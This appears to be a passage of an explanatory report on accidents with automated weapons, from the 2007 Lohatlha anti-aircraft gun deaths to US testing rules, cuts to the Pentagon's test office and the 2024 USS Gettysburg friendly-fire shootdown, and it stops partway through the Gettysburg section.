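On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm Oerlikon GDF Mk V anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in the Northern Cape. The gun, a Swiss design, had two barrels and a computerised aiming system, but neither the crew nor the computer had aimed it at the soldiers. A military board of inquiry found that a mechanical part had broken, although news reports had called the gun a robot and suspected its software.

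### What happened on the firing line

Four days later, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that on the morning of the accident eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing the same way (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). Each had a crew of four, and their targets were on the ground, 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The battery had begun its training at Lohatlha a month earlier without ammunition, and this was its first day with live rounds. An experienced captain was the safety officer.

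After firing began, the gun at the far right had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When the crew started firing again, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired a short burst. The burst hit the nearest gun first and killed or injured soldiers at all the guns along the line.

The layout helps to explain why one burst did so much harm. The guns stood in a line 140 metres long, so when the one at the end turned 90 degrees, it pointed at the other seven. According to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), Lekota told parliament that the shells had struck people from the right and that some had lost their right hands or right legs. Those injuries fit a burst from the end of the line.

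Counts of the injured differ. The first day's press reports gave 11, a military spokesman gave 14 and Lekota gave 15. Mail & Guardian's *Dept of Defence to probe deadly training accident* (2007) may explain the last two figures. The defence force had just corrected an early report of ten deaths to nine, but the article still referred to 24 soldiers while counting only 14 injured. If the supposed tenth victim had survived, the number of injured would be 15. Later articles use both figures.

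### How many shells it fired

Accounts differ on how many rounds the gun fired and how quickly. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, reported that the gun had spun through 360 degrees and emptied two 250-round magazines. The Mail & Guardian's report of Lekota's speech gives 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, while the published text of the speech gives the same number "in under a second". *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) attributes to Lekota a figure of eight shells in two seconds.

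The gun's rate of fire rules some of these out. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or one every 0.11 seconds, so a burst of *n* shots from one barrel takes at least

(*n* − 1) × 60/550 seconds.

| Reported burst | Most one barrel could fire in that time | Most both barrels could fire | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 shells in an eighth of a second | 2 | 4 | No |
| 15–20 shells in under a second | 10 | 20 | Only with both barrels |
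| 8 shells in two seconds | 19 | 38 | Yes |
| Two full 250-round magazines, no time given | – | – | Only if the gun fired for about 27 seconds |

Lekota said that only one barrel fired. One barrel takes 1.5 to 2.1 seconds to fire 15 to 20 shots and about three-quarters of a second to fire eight. The reports may therefore have paired the right numbers of shells with the wrong times, but no source confirms this.

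The account in which the gun emptied its magazines is the least likely of those consistent with its rate of fire. Lekota said each magazine held 137 rounds, which one barrel would take 15 seconds to fire. A gun spinning for that long would also have fired in every direction, but the casualties he described were all to its left.

Hosken and colleagues wrote that a female officer tried to shut the gun down as it fired. She may have tried, but a two-second burst would have left her almost no chance to notice that the gun was turning, understand why and stop it.

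The gun probably also slowed or stopped while it was pointing along the line. At a steady 90 degrees a second, for example, the barrel would have moved about 10 degrees between shots, and only one or two shells would have gone towards the other crews. But one explosive shell can injure several people, and some survivors had shrapnel wounds, so the number of casualties is a poor guide to the number of hits.

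### The "robot cannon" story

Hosken and colleagues blamed a "computer gremlin". The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* asked whether a software glitch was responsible, though it reported that the guns were in manual mode. A week after Lekota's speech, Democracy Now! still called the gun robotic in its headline, *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007).

In the gun's computerised mode, which Lekota called electric mode, the barrels move freely within boundaries that the crew has set in the computer. In manual mode, the crew sights the gun on its target and clamps the barrel in position. All eight guns were in manual mode that day, so no computer should have been aiming them.

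In the first few days after the accident, it was still reasonable to suspect the software. Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on two upgrade programmes for South African air defence artillery, told ITWeb that he had seen one of the guns go out of control several times during firing trials in the mid-1990s. The testers had put a steel pole on each side of the gun and tied a rope between the poles to keep it from swinging, but the gun eventually knocked them down.

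Young saw the trials himself, but he had only heard from others that Oerlikon, the manufacturer, had warned that the Mk V was not designed for fully automatic control. He said South Africa automated the guns anyway, and that Oerlikon took no part because the country was under an arms embargo.

Other specialists doubted the software theory from the start. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quotes Jim O'Halloran, who edited a Jane's reference work on air defence weapons. He thought a shell might have jammed and gone off, igniting other ammunition and spinning the turret. He said this was "not a robot gone out of control". The board later agreed that the cause was mechanical, but blamed a different part.

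According to Engelbrecht, both the board and the police ruled out software in January 2008. The earlier explanation still appears in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa*, where Oyewole, Isike and colleagues (2025) open with the accident and write that it "was believed to be a software error", though they also mention a possible mechanical failure. They cite 2007 news coverage that predates the board's report. They argue that, whatever its cause, the accident shows a danger of automated weapons, but better software would not have kept this part from breaking.

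### The broken pin

Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the board's main finding was that the connection between the "hand-motor actuator selector" lever and the traverse gearbox on gun 124 had broken.

Traverse is a gun's sideways movement. A crew can turn the gun by hand or with a motor, and the lever selects which one drives the gearbox. A small spring pin helped to hold this connection together. A spring pin is a short, hollow steel tube with a slit down its side. It is slightly wider than its hole, so it grips the sides once hammered in. A pin shears when the parts it joins push in opposite directions hard enough to cut it in two.

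Once the pin has sheared, moving the lever may no longer move the mechanism inside. A crew could then set the lever to "hand" while the gearbox was still connected to the motor, which could swing the gun. Alternatively, the gearbox might be connected to neither the motor nor the hand drive, leaving the gun free to turn. Because each barrel sits to one side of the pivot, the recoil from firing only one of them would then push the gun round. Both sequences are inferences from the part's function, since the findings Lekota announced do not include the steps between the broken pin and the swing.

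They also don't explain why the clamp didn't hold the gun in position, as it should have even with a broken selector. Perhaps nobody had refastened it after the repair, or perhaps it held the gun only through the part that broke.

The burst is easier to explain. By Lekota's account, the crew had resumed firing when the gun swung, so they may have intended those shots for the target. In that case, the gun pointed in the wrong direction but did not start firing by itself.

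### Ten more pins and a missing warning

The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. If those ten were scattered at random among the 48, a line of eight guns would include at least one about 87 percent of the time. The army had therefore probably fired guns with sheared pins before without an accident. Something else, perhaps a change made during the repair, may also have been needed to make the gun swing.

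Ordinary firing was a poor test for a sheared pin, which an inspector who knew where to look could have found without firing the gun. Two days before the accident, another battery did the same exercise with eight guns, and each fired 500 to 800 rounds successfully. The Mail & Guardian's report implies that these were the same eight guns. If so, gun 124's pin either sheared after that exercise or was already broken and went unnoticed through several hundred rounds.

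But the army may not have known which part to check. The board's technical committee, made up of independent engineers and scientists, learned that a pin had also failed on a 35 mm gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure, how to correct it, or what maintenance the pins needed. He did not know whether anyone had died in the earlier incident.

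If Young is right that South Africa had upgraded the guns without Oerlikon, the embargo may help explain how the warning went missing, because a manufacturer may not keep track of guns that someone else has upgraded. By 2007, however, Oerlikon had a local agent, Intertechnic, which could have passed on a warning.

Only one side of this dispute is public. Lekota would not name the manufacturer at his press conference and said he did not know whether it had accepted responsibility. Intertechnic did not answer ITWeb's questions in the week of the accident, and news reports on the board's findings include no reply from Oerlikon.

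The soldiers' union put more of the blame on the army. Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported that the South African National Defence Union saw the police ballistics finding of a mechanical malfunction as proof that its concerns about the guns' age and maintenance were justified. The union wanted independent experts to certify similar weapons before soldiers used them again. The ten sheared pins support the demand for inspections, but they are weaker evidence that the army neglected maintenance it knew was necessary, because the manufacturer had apparently never told the army to check the pins.

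### Young's argument about physical stops

The board and the police both found no negligence, but Young told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been some. His information suggested that nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops, which physically limit how far it can turn. He said the end-stops would also have cut off the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems, and that fitting them should be standard practice.

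The board's finding disproved Young's earlier suspicion of the software, but his argument about stops does not depend on what made the gun turn. His argument also makes the missing warning a weaker excuse, because the army did not need to know about the pin to see that a gun should not be able to point at the crew beside it.

Stops would not have interfered with the exercise. With stops that let it turn 30 degrees to either side, each gun could still have covered an area about 1,700 metres wide at the distance of the nearest targets, and its barrel would have stayed at least 60 degrees away from the next gun in the line. The 1990s trials with rope and poles had shown that the stops would need to be solid.

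The computerised boundaries applied only in electric mode. Choosing manual mode, the less automated setting, removed that safeguard and left the clamp as the only limit on the barrel's movement that Lekota described for that mode. When the clamp did not hold, apparently nothing else kept the gun from turning. Warships avoid relying on a single safeguard of this kind by fitting separate firing cut-outs.

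Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, said in a statement reproduced in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* that the gun had static safety pins to limit its firing area, as well as the mechanical pin that had broken. He and Young agree that the gun was built to take stops of some kind, but neither sat on the board or gave a source.

Whether missing stops would amount to negligence depends on what the rules required. If the army had stops for these guns and its range rules called for them, someone failed to fit them or to check. If the rules did not mention stops, the officers on the range may have followed every instruction, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the rules. In that case, the board's finding of no negligence could be correct even if Young was right about the stops.

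The full report might settle the question, but the defence force kept it private. Lekota had promised a transparent investigation, and according to Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007), the board's task included deciding whether anyone was criminally or civilly liable. By January 2008 the report was complete, and officials had discussed it with the families. According to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), Lekota's spokesman told reporters that the full report would probably not be released. Under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, the ministry still described the matter as sensitive and said that the chief of the defence force would brief her personally if she asked.

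Engineers outside the army learned something about how the investigation worked when Kirsten (2008) presented it as a case study, *Accident investigation*, at a South African science conference. A failure review board identified what had failed, and the technical committee then investigated that failure.

### What the army did with the guns

The defence force stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. The board then recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before crews trained on them again, and training without live ammunition. It also recommended redesigning the guns to make them safer to handle, and requalifying them for the army with a new operational test.

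The inspection at least began, since someone had to examine the guns to find the ten sheared pins. Evidence for the redesign and the operational test is missing. The army kept the guns, and Army Technology later reported a $446,898 order for spares and accessories from Intertechnic, Oerlikon's local agent. Army Technology also blamed the deaths on a design flaw.

In March 2014, the German company Rheinmetall, Oerlikon's successor, won a contract to modernise South Africa's air defence artillery. Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group* reports that the army had acquired the original guns in 1963 and upgraded 48 of them to the Mk V standard in 1990, so some of their parts may have been more than 40 years old when the accident happened.

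Rheinmetall's *Major order* emphasises performance. It promised new fire control units that would make the twin guns more accurate, with the whole package due by 2017. The published descriptions of the contract do not mention the selector lever, physical stops or the requalification test that the board had wanted.

The legal outcome is also unclear. In January 2008, the Northern Cape police gave their file to the local director of public prosecutions, who was expected to order a public inquest into whether anyone was to blame. The Labour Department was investigating separately. Later coverage of the accident includes neither an inquest verdict nor the department's findings.

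## Safety and testing rules for automated weapons since 1983

The United States developed its rules for automated weapons in stages. It introduced weapon safety reviews and a system safety standard in the 1960s, an independent operational test office in 1983, a directive on autonomy in 2012, and a manual for testing AI in 2024. Accidents directly prompted only the 1960s measures, and those accidents involved rockets and missiles that did not choose their own targets. The directive and the manual cite no accidents, even where their wording closely matches the findings of an accident investigation.

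### Two rules that came from accidents

On 29 July 1967, an electrical surge fired a rocket from a jet parked on the deck of the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, off Vietnam. The rocket hit another jet and started a fire that killed 134 sailors. In response, the Navy created the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. Before a weapon goes to sea, its developers must show the board which hazards they have found and how they control them, and a specialist panel examines the software.

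The board was about two decades old when the Phalanx on USS El Paso killed an officer aboard USS Iwo Jima. It mainly reviews weapons and how they are installed, but the danger that day also depended on where Iwo Jima was.

The system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, has a similar origin. In the early 1960s, several American Atlas and Titan nuclear missiles exploded in or near their silos. The Air Force, which had been correcting faults after each accident, then told contractors to look for hazards before building anything. The Pentagon extended this approach to all the services in 1969 with the first edition of the standard.

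### How MIL-STD-882 grades software

To rate the risk from a mechanical part, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. They can use tests and service records to estimate how often a spring pin shears, for instance. Software doesn't wear out, but a faulty rule produces the same error whenever the same conditions arise, and how often they arise depends on where the weapon is used. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hazard.

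This method entered the standard in 1993. No particular accident is known to have prompted it. The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, has five categories of control:

1. Autonomous: the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably detect an error and step in before harm occurs.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in. This category also covers displays that require an operator to act immediately to prevent an accident.
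3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another device must complete the command, or the software supplies information for a critical decision. In either case, several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
4. Influential: the software supplies safety-related information, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it.
5. No safety impact.

Engineers combine the category with the worst credible harm to get a number from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work.

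| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety functions in depth. Level 2 drops the code analysis, and level 3 also drops the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires no safety work.

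A gun like Phalanx in automatic mode, for example, could fire while it is pointing at a friendly ship. That could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. The software picks the target and closes the firing circuit, and a 60-round burst lasts just over a second, so nobody can detect the error and stop the burst. The firing command is therefore in category 1, and the table puts it at level 1.

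Designers could add a firing cut-out with its own direction sensor to block firing into the sector where the friendly ship is. If the cut-out can always act in time, the command moves to category 2, but the software still needs level 1 work because an error could still kill. If a sailor must also press a trigger, and several independent safeguards remain, the command could move to category 3 and level 2.

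The grade is valid only if those safeguards are present when the weapon is used. The Patriot's classification software might have qualified for category 3, because the crew, the IFF system and the link to headquarters could each, in principle, catch a wrong label. In Kuwait, none of the three caught the error, so the software had far more control over the outcome than category 3 implies.

The software grade also doesn't cover mechanical failures like the one at Lohatlha, where a pin sheared. Engineers would have had to find that hazard through the ordinary analysis of severity and probability, and the South African army apparently didn't know it could happen.

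### An independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. The armed services still run most operational tests, but the office approves the test plans for major weapons, checks that the conditions are realistic and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

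In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross attribute the creation of DOT&E, the weapons testing office, to rifle failures in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York gun (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office. Warren and Norcross take this history from *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Both documents oppose cuts to the office, so they are weak evidence of why Congress created it in 1983.

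Only the Sergeant York gun's earlier troubles could have influenced the vote to create the office. The operational tests that led to the gun's cancellation took place in 1985, when the office already existed and assessed them. Sergeant York was probably one influence among several, and Congress seems to have been worried about weapons that didn't work rather than weapons that attacked their own side.

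The office can expose a problem but cannot make anyone fix it, as its repeated findings about Patriot training showed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In November 2012, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the Pentagon's first policy on autonomy in weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

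The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text in January 2023 and kept its number. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the new version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds principles for AI and a flowchart for approvals.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The definition covers fratricide and the shooting down of an airliner, whether the cause was a broken part, a wrong label or a confused crew.

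The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of such engagements but gives no number. It states that reducing failures does not mean a weapon should never fire. The officials who approve each weapon are therefore left to weigh the risk of killing friendly forces against the risk of missing an enemy.

Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Developers must look for unexpected behaviour as well as check the behaviour they designed.

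Controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and must give clear feedback on the system's status. They should show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. In the Patriot accident that killed Nathan White, a display that did this would have warned the tactical director that readying the launchers would let them fire.

After the first operational test, any change needs enough testing to show that it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new mode, testers must examine how the weapon behaves in that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

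These provisions mainly cover changes to the weapon and its surroundings, but the Patriot standby rule of March 2003 changed only procedure. The directive also calls for periodic reviews of tactics and training, though a rule that commanders introduce during a war could easily take effect before anyone reviews it.

Another provision requires officials to confirm, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is useful after an accident, but each correction also needs testing.

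### Which weapons get a senior review

Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

Most of the weapons in the accidents described so far would not need this extra scrutiny, which is reserved for less familiar weapons. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against missiles and other equipment when attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to respond to. Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode fit that description, though the testing requirements still apply to them.

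The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The term means something different in MIL-STD-882, where semi-autonomous software may act without a person as long as an independent safeguard has time to stop it.

The directive counts a homing missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Such a missile can still hit something nobody selected, as the Patriot interceptor did in Hawley's account of White's death.

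The 2003 Patriot shootdowns preceded the directive and may have influenced it, since its list of possible failures includes human error and poor interaction between people and machines. But the text names no incident, the resemblance alone doesn't establish a cause, and no other link is documented.

### Whether the directive has been replaced

The January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. A presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. No replacement seems to have been made public by early December, though a classified or unannounced revision is possible.

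The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It requires testing to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. It doesn't specify how the new directive should treat operator interfaces or retesting, so the rules on either could become stricter or looser.

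### The test manual for AI-enabled weapons

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101), which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do. The manual implements existing testing policy, including Directive 3000.09, and does not mention any accidents.

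A learning-based system derives its rules from patterns in data. Training the same system twice on the same data can produce two models that behave differently. Testers therefore need to know when and how often developers retrain a model, including during the tests.

The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to adjust it. They share the third with the testers to measure the finished model. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, and it must not contain any examples from the other three.

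The last test set is kept secret because developers who know its examples can tune a model to pass them without making it better at anything else. It must also include conditions missing from the training data, and false or corrupted inputs. For an air defence weapon, those could include a friendly jet with a dead transponder, or interference that looks like a missile.

Testers must then evaluate the model inside the complete weapon, with its crew. They measure how much work the system can handle, how well operators can predict what it will do, and whether they notice and correct unexpected behaviour. The manual calls for quantitative measures of the operators' thinking and physical state, which is a clear advance on the questionnaires used in the PDB-6 test.

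Once the weapon is in service, its managers must watch for data drift, which occurs when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. They must decide in advance how much drift will trigger new tests. The testers also support ways to shut the system down or return it to an earlier version if it starts to behave badly.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because testers understand that method best. Its largest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. A weapon that learned its tactics in simulated battles could therefore fall partly outside the manual, although Directive 3000.09 would still require testers to show that its AI is robust.

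The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for engineers working on earlier stages of development and covers the difficulties that arise when a system has little or no human control.

### British and international rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess risks and gather evidence of safety throughout a system's life. The document puts into practice ethical principles the ministry announced in 2022, so general AI policy explains it better than the loss of the Tornado in 2003.

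On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft them, but The Science Diplomat reported that governments had not decided whether the rules would be legally binding.

### The cuts at the test office

Five months after its director approved the AI manual, DOT&E lost most of its staff. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to keep no more than 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, though the office could later ask for some of it back.

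Hegseth gave two reasons for the cuts in his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025, he defended a wider overhaul of weapons buying, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

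Fielding a weapon early may save soldiers who would otherwise die waiting for it. This argument is strongest for weapons whose main risk is that they might not work. If a weapon may attack its own side, fielding it early can move that risk from the test range to the battlefield.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Former senior defence officials were more divided. They told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for its article *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that weapons might reach troops sooner, but at the risk of losing critical independent oversight.

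Sources disagree about the office's size before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians at the time of the order. The order removed between 63 and 76 percent of the civilian workforce or its posts, depending on the starting figure.

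The best account of what followed is *Weapon Systems Testing*, an audit that the Government Accountability Office released on 30 June 2026. Its breakdown of authorised civilian posts before the cuts adds up to 89, and it does not explain why this differs from the figure of 126.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
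| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, mostly for space and cyber work. Military Times reported that the reorganisation had abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and one whose work included emerging technologies. Their work was among the most relevant to automated weapons. Some of the missile defence work may have moved to the new space and strategic team.

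The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had not been below 237 in the previous four years. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

Although the office's list of programmes is shorter, each authorised civilian post has more of them to cover. There were between 2.1 and 3.0 programmes per post before the cuts, depending on the starting figure, and about 3.8 afterwards, an increase of roughly 30 to 80 percent even without counting the lost contractors.

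Expertise may matter more than the ratio. Staff told GAO they had been assigned programmes in fields they did not know, and Military Times singled out electronic warfare as a gap. An evaluator without that background might not think to ask for a test in which interference creates a false target. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when the contract ended.

GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. It found no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a defect that the office would have caught without the changes. This is weak reassurance after only a year, because a rare fault can stay hidden until combat, and the office will have no record of a fault it missed.

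The greatest risk may be in weapons that the Pentagon buys through its faster route, the middle tier of acquisition. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests however the Pentagon buys a weapon, and whether or not the office oversees it. But as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts. For the other 95 or so, the service that wants the weapon largely judges for itself whether the tests were good enough.

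Testing policy has other weaknesses that predate the cuts. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that the services involve testers while still planning a purchase. Involving them earlier would address Hawley's complaint that serious evaluation comes too late for a redesign. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one of the recommendations. According to the Warren and Norcross letter, the Pentagon had not carried out any of them by August 2026.

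Outsiders also have less information about weapons testing. By 31 July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. The public had learned from those reports about the continuing problems with the Patriot's software and training.

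## Missiles that hit friendly ships and aircraft, 2020–2026

Between May 2020 and December 2026, a missile killed 19 Iranian sailors during a naval exercise, and five American fighter jets went down after their own side or an ally fired on them. Investigators have publicly linked only one of these cases to faults in automated systems. In that case, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting.

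### Konarak, May 2020

An Iranian warship hit the Iranian navy's support vessel Konarak with a missile during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman. The strike killed 19 people and injured 15 sailors, according to Abraham in *Iran war*, a Gulf News article on friendly fire. Abraham doesn't explain why the missile hit Konarak, but a weakness in homing missiles makes any ship near a practice target vulnerable.

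Many anti-ship missiles carry a small radar. The launching crew gives the missile a position, and it navigates most of the way there on its own. It then turns on its radar, searches the sea ahead and steers towards an echo that fits its selection rule, such as the strongest or the one nearest the expected position. The missile sends no identification friend or foe (IFF) query, so it cannot rule out a friendly support ship that fits the rule.

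The search can cover a wide area. If the radar turns on at distance *R* and looks an angle *θ* to each side, it covers a width of

2*R* tan *θ*.

At a range of 10 kilometres, a missile seeker that scans 20 degrees to each side covers a width of about 7.3 kilometres. A support ship 3 kilometres to one side of the target would be inside that search area.

The ship may also return a stronger echo than the practice target. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a ship that reflects 100 times as much radar energy would return an equally strong echo from about 3.2 times as far away. These figures are illustrative and do not describe the Iranian missile.

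Range rules can address this by keeping ships out of the whole area the missile might search, plus a margin for navigation errors, not just off the line between launcher and target. A crew that has been placing targets starts out next to them, so the range officer should confirm their ship's position just before launch. Turning the missile's radar on later, or narrowing its search, shrinks the area to clear. An inert warhead and a remote destruct command limit the harm if the missile still locks onto the wrong ship. Abraham doesn't say which of these precautions the Iranian navy took.

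### A cruiser out of practice with its strike group

In December 2024, Gettysburg was responsible for air defence in the strike group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group was in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, were attacking ships with drones and missiles. At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December, early on 22 December local time, Gettysburg fired at two of Truman's jets as they returned to the carrier.

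The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times quote it at length.

The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the group's first strikes on Houthi targets, which took place three days later. A strike group official told investigators that an earlier group exercise at sea had lasted only two days. The crews had worked through a list of tasks without time to learn from what went wrong.

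The plan for that night also had gaps. The air defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's defence briefing, and some of the units involved never received it. When the Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, the strike group switched some of its attack jets to defending against drones and missiles. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

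### How the friendly labels disappeared

Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have marked the returning jets as friendly. Ships and aircraft share tracks over Link 16, a radio network, and each aircraft also uses it to report its own position and identity. A jet that fails to answer an IFF query can therefore still appear as friendly through Link 16. On Gettysburg, however, both systems had been unreliable for weeks.

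The ship also used Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. The faults in this table come from the investigation, as quoted by TWZ. The effects are inferences from how the systems work.

| Fault | Likely effect on what the crew saw |
|---|---|
| "Stale" IFF replies | Old replies stayed on the screen after the aircraft had moved |
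| Missing Mode 5 replies | An aircraft could answer the encrypted query without the answer appearing |
| IFF not matching CEC | A friendly reply and the same aircraft's radar track stayed separate |
| IFF "spiral tracks" | Replies probably formed a curving path that no aircraft had flown |
| Link 16 losses | Aircraft's reports of their own position and identity did not arrive |
| Reduced coverage by the ship's main radar | The crew had less time to follow the jets before judging them |
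| Radar trouble on an E-2D surveillance plane | The crew lost a dependable second view from the air |

The main radar's coverage was a deliberate restriction, because Gettysburg's helicopter was landing. The ship restored full coverage only shortly before it fired.

Link 16 went down completely from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time. That outage alone can't explain the missing labels, because the network had been back for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired. But the investigation also lists a problem with the position and identity reports, which could have persisted while the rest of the network was working.

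Nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the control room changed shifts while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know that IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim, without naming its source, that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. At that rate, a crew could easily have stopped thinking failures were worth reporting.

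The handover mattered because a missing reply means much less when IFF is broken. Suppose there are *n* friendly aircraft in the air for every enemy missile, and a friendly aircraft's reply fails to reach the screen with probability *q*. Missiles never reply. The chance that a track without a reply is a missile is then

1 / (1 + *nq*).

If there are ten friendly aircraft for each missile and IFF fails 2 percent of the time, a contact that doesn't reply has an 83 percent chance of being a missile. If IFF fails half the time, the chance falls to 17 percent. An operator who believes IFF is working will therefore treat a missing reply as strong evidence of an attack, when it may be only weak evidence.

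The cruiser's crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. That belief sets *n* to zero in the formula, which makes the chance 100 percent no matter how badly IFF is working. Checking that belief did not require a working IFF system or data link, because Truman's crew knew which jets had yet to land. But some radio messages went unanswered as the aircraft returned, and the carrier and the cruiser gave pilots conflicting information.

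### From an unknown track to two missiles

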